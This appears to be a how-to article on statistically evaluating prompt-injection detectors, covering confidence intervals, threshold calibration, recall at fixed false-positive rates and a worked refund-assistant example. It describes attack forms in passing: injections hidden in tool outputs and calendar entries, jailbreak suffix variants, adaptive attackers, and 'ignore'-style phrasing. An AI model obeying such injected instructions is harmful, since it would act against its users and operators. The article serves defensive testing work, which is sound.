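A user can try a few sentences from a forum thread in minutes, while a proper test on their own messages can take days. Doing the quick checks first makes sense because some detectors will fail them and won't need the longer test.

1. Read the model card for the split, the number of attacks and benign prompts in the test, the threshold and the data sources.
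2. Check whether the scores fit each other and the stated class balance.
3. Rerun the published test, if its data are public.
4. Test the detector on a labeled sample of one's own traffic.

The first two steps take a few minutes each. When a detail is missing, a cautious user will assume the less flattering possibility, for example that a score on an unnamed split comes from validation data. The omission isn't a reason to reject the detector. If the scores are inconsistent with each other, the user can ask the publisher for the numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives used to calculate them.

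The third step mainly tests the user's own setup. The *Prompt Injection Guardrail* card lists a speed of 20–30 milliseconds per prompt on a laptop GPU, so deepset's 116 test prompts would take about three seconds. If a classifier doesn't reproduce its published result almost exactly, the user should look for a setup error before going further.

Only the fourth step shows how the detector handles the user's own messages, and its result depends on how many of them the user tests.

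### How far luck can move a score

The *Prompt Injection Guardrail* card reports 53 correct answers out of 53 on a hand-written set. A detector with a true accuracy of 95% would get all 53 right about one time in 15, since 0.95⁵³ is 0.066.

A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. The textbook formula is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the measured rate and n the number of prompts. For a perfect score on 53 prompts, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that the detector never errs. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) points out this flaw and shows that the formula also does poorly on less extreme results. In the paper's simulations with 100 test items, the formula's "95%" intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

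They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which also comes out among the best methods for yes/no results in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026). With z = 1.96, the Wilson limits are

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For a perfect score, the lower limit simplifies to n/(n + z²), which is 53/56.84 = 93.2% here. In Python, SciPy's `binomtest(53, 53).proportion_ci(method="wilson")` gives the same answer.

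Recall is measured on the 27 attacks among the 53 prompts, and the false positive rate on the 26 benign ones.

| Result on the card | Measured rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 53 of 53 prompts correct | accuracy 100% | 93.2–100% |
| 27 of 27 attacks caught | recall 100% | 87.5–100% |
| 0 of 26 benign prompts flagged | false positive rate 0% | 0–12.9% |
| 58 of 60 attacks caught in the clean holdout | recall 96.7% | 88.6–99.1% |

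A detector that wrongly flags one harmless message in ten could easily have produced this perfect score. The publisher also used the 53 prompts to guide three rounds of development, which probably raised the score, and the interval can't correct for that. The holdout avoids this problem but has no harmless prompts, so it can't measure false alarms.

#### How many messages to test

When a test produces no false alarms, a quick calculation gives an upper bound on the true false positive rate. If that rate is f, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n benign messages is (1 − f)ⁿ, and setting this to 5% gives f ≈ 3/n. So if 300 benign messages produce no false alarms, the true rate is probably below 1%. This bound is one-sided, and the upper end of the two-sided Wilson interval is slightly higher, at 1.3%.

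To plan a test, a user can guess the rate p, choose a margin of error d, and calculate

n = z² × p(1 − p) / d²

At 95% confidence, estimating a false positive rate of 1% to within half a percentage point takes 3.84 × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.005² ≈ 1,521 benign messages. Estimating a recall of 90% to within five points takes 3.84 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² ≈ 139 attacks. Halving the margin of error quadruples the number of messages needed. Estimating a false positive rate of 0.1% to within 0.05 points takes about 15,400 benign messages.

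These formulas assume that every message is a separate piece of evidence, which is often untrue of attacks. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors that read a language model's internal activations. The 500 prompts in one attack family, SAA, all made the same request and differed mainly in the string of characters at the end. With the language model Llama-2, one detector caught 11.4% of them, which would give a narrow Wilson interval of 9% to 15%. But a small change in the threshold, which raised the false positive rate from 5.4% to 7.6%, made the detector catch all 500, so the prompts behaved almost like a single prompt. A user with 140 attacks should therefore count how many different ideas they contain, because 140 rewordings of five jailbreaks are closer to a sample of five.

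Users comparing two detectors should run both on the same messages. As Bowyer and colleagues explain, messages that are hard for one detector tend to be hard for the other, so the difference between their scores depends much less on which messages happened to be chosen.

### Setting the threshold before the test

Choosing the threshold on the test sample inflates the score, just as choosing a checkpoint on it does. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* (Levis, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) measured this inflation by repeatedly drawing small studies from a pool of 44,503 people and choosing the best cutoff afresh in each. The share of depressed people the questionnaire appeared to catch was too high by an average of 6.4 percentage points with 100 people per study, and 1.8 points with 1,000. Only about 10% of the pool had depression,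 so a study of 100 people had around ten cases, and a detector test with ten attacks would be just as unreliable.

Researchers who build detectors make this mistake too. *PromptShield* chose its thresholds on the data used for its final scores, and acknowledges that it should have used validation data. The remedy is a separate calibration sample:

1. Collect 2,000 ordinary messages, remove any attacks, and record the detector's score for each.
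2. For a target false positive rate of 1%, set the threshold at the 21st-highest score, so that 20 messages score above it.
3. Write the threshold down and leave it alone.
4. Measure recall and the false positive rate on other messages.

Even then, the true false positive rate will usually be between 0.6% and 1.5%, because of chance in the calibration sample. The user should also keep the scores unrounded, because the threshold may need several decimal places. *PromptShield* needed a threshold of 0.99988 to bring Meta's first Prompt Guard down to about 1% false positives.

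The calibration messages have to resemble real traffic. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for 5% false positives on a curated collection of instructions, then applied them to prompts that real users had typed. One detector's false positive rate was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the language model it was attached to. Setting the thresholds on real users' prompts lowered the rate to between 3.2% and 5.4%.

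A threshold also applies to only one version of a detector. When *PIDS-Bench* trained the same detector five times, changing only the random starting point, the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. Anyone who installs an updated version needs to calibrate the threshold again.

### Recall at a fixed false positive rate

People who run a detector usually know roughly how many false alarms they can tolerate. They need to know how many attacks the detector catches within that limit, which F1 doesn't measure.

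Goehausen and Sousa report their detector's results at two thresholds. The first gives an F1 of 98.7% with a false positive rate of 4.2%, and the second gives an F1 of 97.4% with a rate of 1.0%. A user choosing by F1 would pick the first. It has higher recall, 98.9% instead of 95.4%, but on 10,000 harmless messages a day it would raise 420 false alarms instead of 100. The extra false alarms have little effect on F1 because, judging by the reported scores, about 73% of the test prompts were attacks.

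AUC can mislead in a similar way. In *PromptShield*'s comparison, Prompt Guard had a higher AUC than InjecGuard (0.874 against 0.765), but at a false positive rate of 1% it caught fewer attacks (12.8% against 20.4%).

Recall at 1% false positives still depends on the test data. Meta had reported 71% for Prompt Guard at the same rate. An average can also hide a complete failure on one type of attack, as with SAA, so it helps to break recall down by type. Since a user's limit on false positives may not be 1%, a publisher can give recall at 1%, 5% and 10%, as Akinrele and Gowda did.

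### Building a sample from one's own traffic

The sample should include ordinary messages, harmless messages that resemble attacks, and real attacks. The user should score the three groups separately, because mixing 100 harmless lookalikes into the ordinary messages would make the false positive rate look far worse than it will be in use.

A user can estimate a detector's false positive rate on ordinary messages without labeling all of them. If attacks are rare, nearly all of a random sample is benign, so the user only has to read the messages that the detector flags and count how many are harmless. With 1,500 messages and a false positive rate near 1%, that means reading about 15. The same method works for calibration, where only the highest-scoring messages need checking. It can't measure recall, because the missed attacks are among the unread messages.

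Harmless test prompts that resemble attacks should come from real conversations where possible. An early version of the *Prompt Injection Guardrail* detector flagged a user's request to drop an earlier question about Python and ask about JavaScript as an attack, with high confidence. Its publisher fixed this by adding similar examples to the training data. *PIDS-Bench* found that such training can nearly eliminate false alarms on harmless prompts written to imitate attacks, while leaving many on similar prompts from public collections. Prompts that a user invents in the usual style may therefore be an easy test for the detector.

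Test attacks should come from sources absent from the detector's training data. At a 1% false positive rate, PIGuard caught almost none of the injections in AgentDojo but 95.1% of those in BIPIA, a public benchmark built from emails, tables and code. Liu found 1,116 BIPIA inputs in PIGuard's training data. None contained the exact attacks used in the test, but they had the same form. Varying the grammar of the attacks also helps. The *Prompt Injection Guardrail* detector missed two holdout attacks, neither of which used a verb such as "ignore". One asked what was in the "protocol sheet" above the user's first message.

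#### Testing the text the detector will see

If a test attack is hidden in a calendar entry, the detector should receive the whole entry, including its formatting. Protect AI's second detector flagged 1.2% of ordinary business emails in Liu's tests, but 30.1% of the harmless tool outputs in AgentDojo. An agent usually needs several tool outputs to finish a task, so these false alarms would have interrupted 69.1% of tasks.

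Long documents create a similar problem, because some software cuts them into short windows and flags the whole document if any window looks suspicious. If each window has a false positive rate of p and the windows are independent, a document with N windows has a false positive rate of 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) gives the example of a 2,000-word document with 402 windows, where a rate of 1% per window becomes 98% per document. The true figure should be lower, because with a new window about every five words, the windows probably overlap and so aren't independent. Still, a user should count false alarms per document instead of per window.

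For agents, Liu's method avoids most of the labeling. Liu took tasks with a known correct sequence of tool calls and ran those calls without a language model, which guaranteed that every output was harmless. Liu then planted an attack in the data and reran the calls. Any output that changed contained the attack. A company with a test copy of its own systems could do the same.

In Liu's study, detectors that raised many false alarms on AgentDojo also tended to do so on a second simulated workplace (the rank correlation was 0.67, where 1 means the same order). For recall, the correlation was only 0.28, too weak to distinguish from chance. So if a user relies on only one published result, a false positive rate measured on similar text is probably the better choice, and recall is better measured on the user's own data.

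### A worked example

A fictional travel company has an assistant that answers 10,000 messages a day and can issue refunds. The company guesses that ten of those messages are attacks. It is considering a detector whose card lists 99% recall at a 0.5% false positive rate, measured on a random split of public data. The card includes the underlying counts, the scores are consistent with each other, and the company reproduces the scores on the public test set.

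The staff decide they can accept about 100 false alarms a day, or 1% of messages. At the default threshold of 0.5, the tool flags 64 harmless messages out of 2,000 from March, which would mean 320 false alarms a day. They raise the threshold until the tool flags only 20, then test the new setting on 1,500 ordinary messages from April and 140 attacks.

The detector flags 18 of the 1,500 harmless messages (1.2%) and catches 112 of the 140 attacks (80%).

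| Per day | Expected from the card | Expected from the company's test | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 50 | 120 | 76–189 |
| Missed attacks | 0.1 | 2 | 1.4–2.7 |

The false positive rate is slightly over the 1% limit, but the limit is well within the interval. The staff don't change the threshold, because if they raised it a little and reported the new result on the same 1,500 messages, those messages would no longer be a separate test.

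The missed attacks are a bigger problem, at 20 times the number expected from the card. Half of the 140 attacks came from a recent public collection, and the detector caught 66 of those 70. Staff wrote the other 70 around the company's own refund rules, and the detector caught 46 of them. If real attackers mostly write attacks like the staff's, the company should expect 3.4 missed attacks a day instead of 2. The detector also flagged 22 of 100 harmless messages that resemble attacks, such as "Ignore my last message, I meant Tuesday."

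Blocking every flagged message would turn away about 120 customers a day to stop eight attacks, so the company decides against it. Instead, the assistant answers flagged messages as usual but passes any refund request in them to a person. About 5% of conversations involve a refund, so if false alarms are spread evenly, around six customers a day will wait. Because the detector will miss some attacks, the company also caps automatic refunds at $50 for everyone.

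If the company had relied on the card's figures, it might have skipped the cap. The same test results might not justify running the detector at all if the assistant could only answer questions about baggage.

### Attackers who adapt, and customers' privacy

Testing a detector on a fixed set of attacks doesn't measure how well it handles someone who keeps trying. If each new version of an attack has an 80% chance of being caught, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten gets through is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. An attacker who can see which messages the detector blocks will probably do better by learning from each failure. Liu therefore treats recall figures from fixed benchmarks as upper bounds. A company can limit repeated attempts from one account and ask someone to spend a day attacking the system, but neither will give it a recall figure it can rely on against future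 attackers.

A new product or a holiday season can also bring in ordinary messages unlike those in the sample, so the false positive rate needs rechecking from time to time. Reading a few dozen flagged messages each month is usually enough to notice a large change.

Testing on real messages also means employees read what customers wrote, sometimes including health or payment details. The company may need a legal basis for this. It can run the detector on its own computers, show employees a copy with the names removed, and delete the sample afterward. The detector should still score the original text, since removing names could change the result. Examples written for the test avoid the privacy problem, but they may not resemble real use.

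### What a publisher should report

Medicine already has a checklist, STARD-AI, for reporting studies of AI diagnostic tests. *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies* describes the plan to extend an older checklist for diagnostic tests in general. The finished version appeared in 2025, and *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* warns that its length could put people off. A hobbyist who trained a detector in an afternoon is even less likely to fill in a long form, so the minimum reporting requirements for a model card have to be short.

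| What to report | What it lets a user do |
|---|---|
| Attacks caught and missed, benign prompts flagged and passed, for each test set | calculate every usual score except AUC, and its interval |
| Sources of the training and test data, and how duplicates were removed | choose attacks the detector hasn't seen |
| Whether the test set influenced training or the choice of version | judge whether the score is likely to be too high |
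| The threshold, and the data used to set it | reproduce the verdicts |
| Recall at a stated false positive rate, by type of attack | see which attacks get through |
| False positives on ordinary text and on harmless imitations, separately | estimate daily false alarms |
| What counts as an attack | tell a mistake from a difference in definition |
| Model version, input format and handling of long texts | run the detector as intended |
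| What the publisher did not test | know where the score doesn't apply |

The false positive rate deserves particular attention because Goehausen and Sousa found that competitors published it less often than any other common metric. Goehausen and Sousa's list of untested areas is a good model for the last row because it names specific gaps, such as voice messages, very long documents and attackers who adapt.

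Most of these entries need only a few words. For the hand-written set on the *Prompt Injection Guardrail* card, the first row would read "27 of 27 attacks caught, 0 of 26 benign prompts flagged" and the third would read "set used during development."
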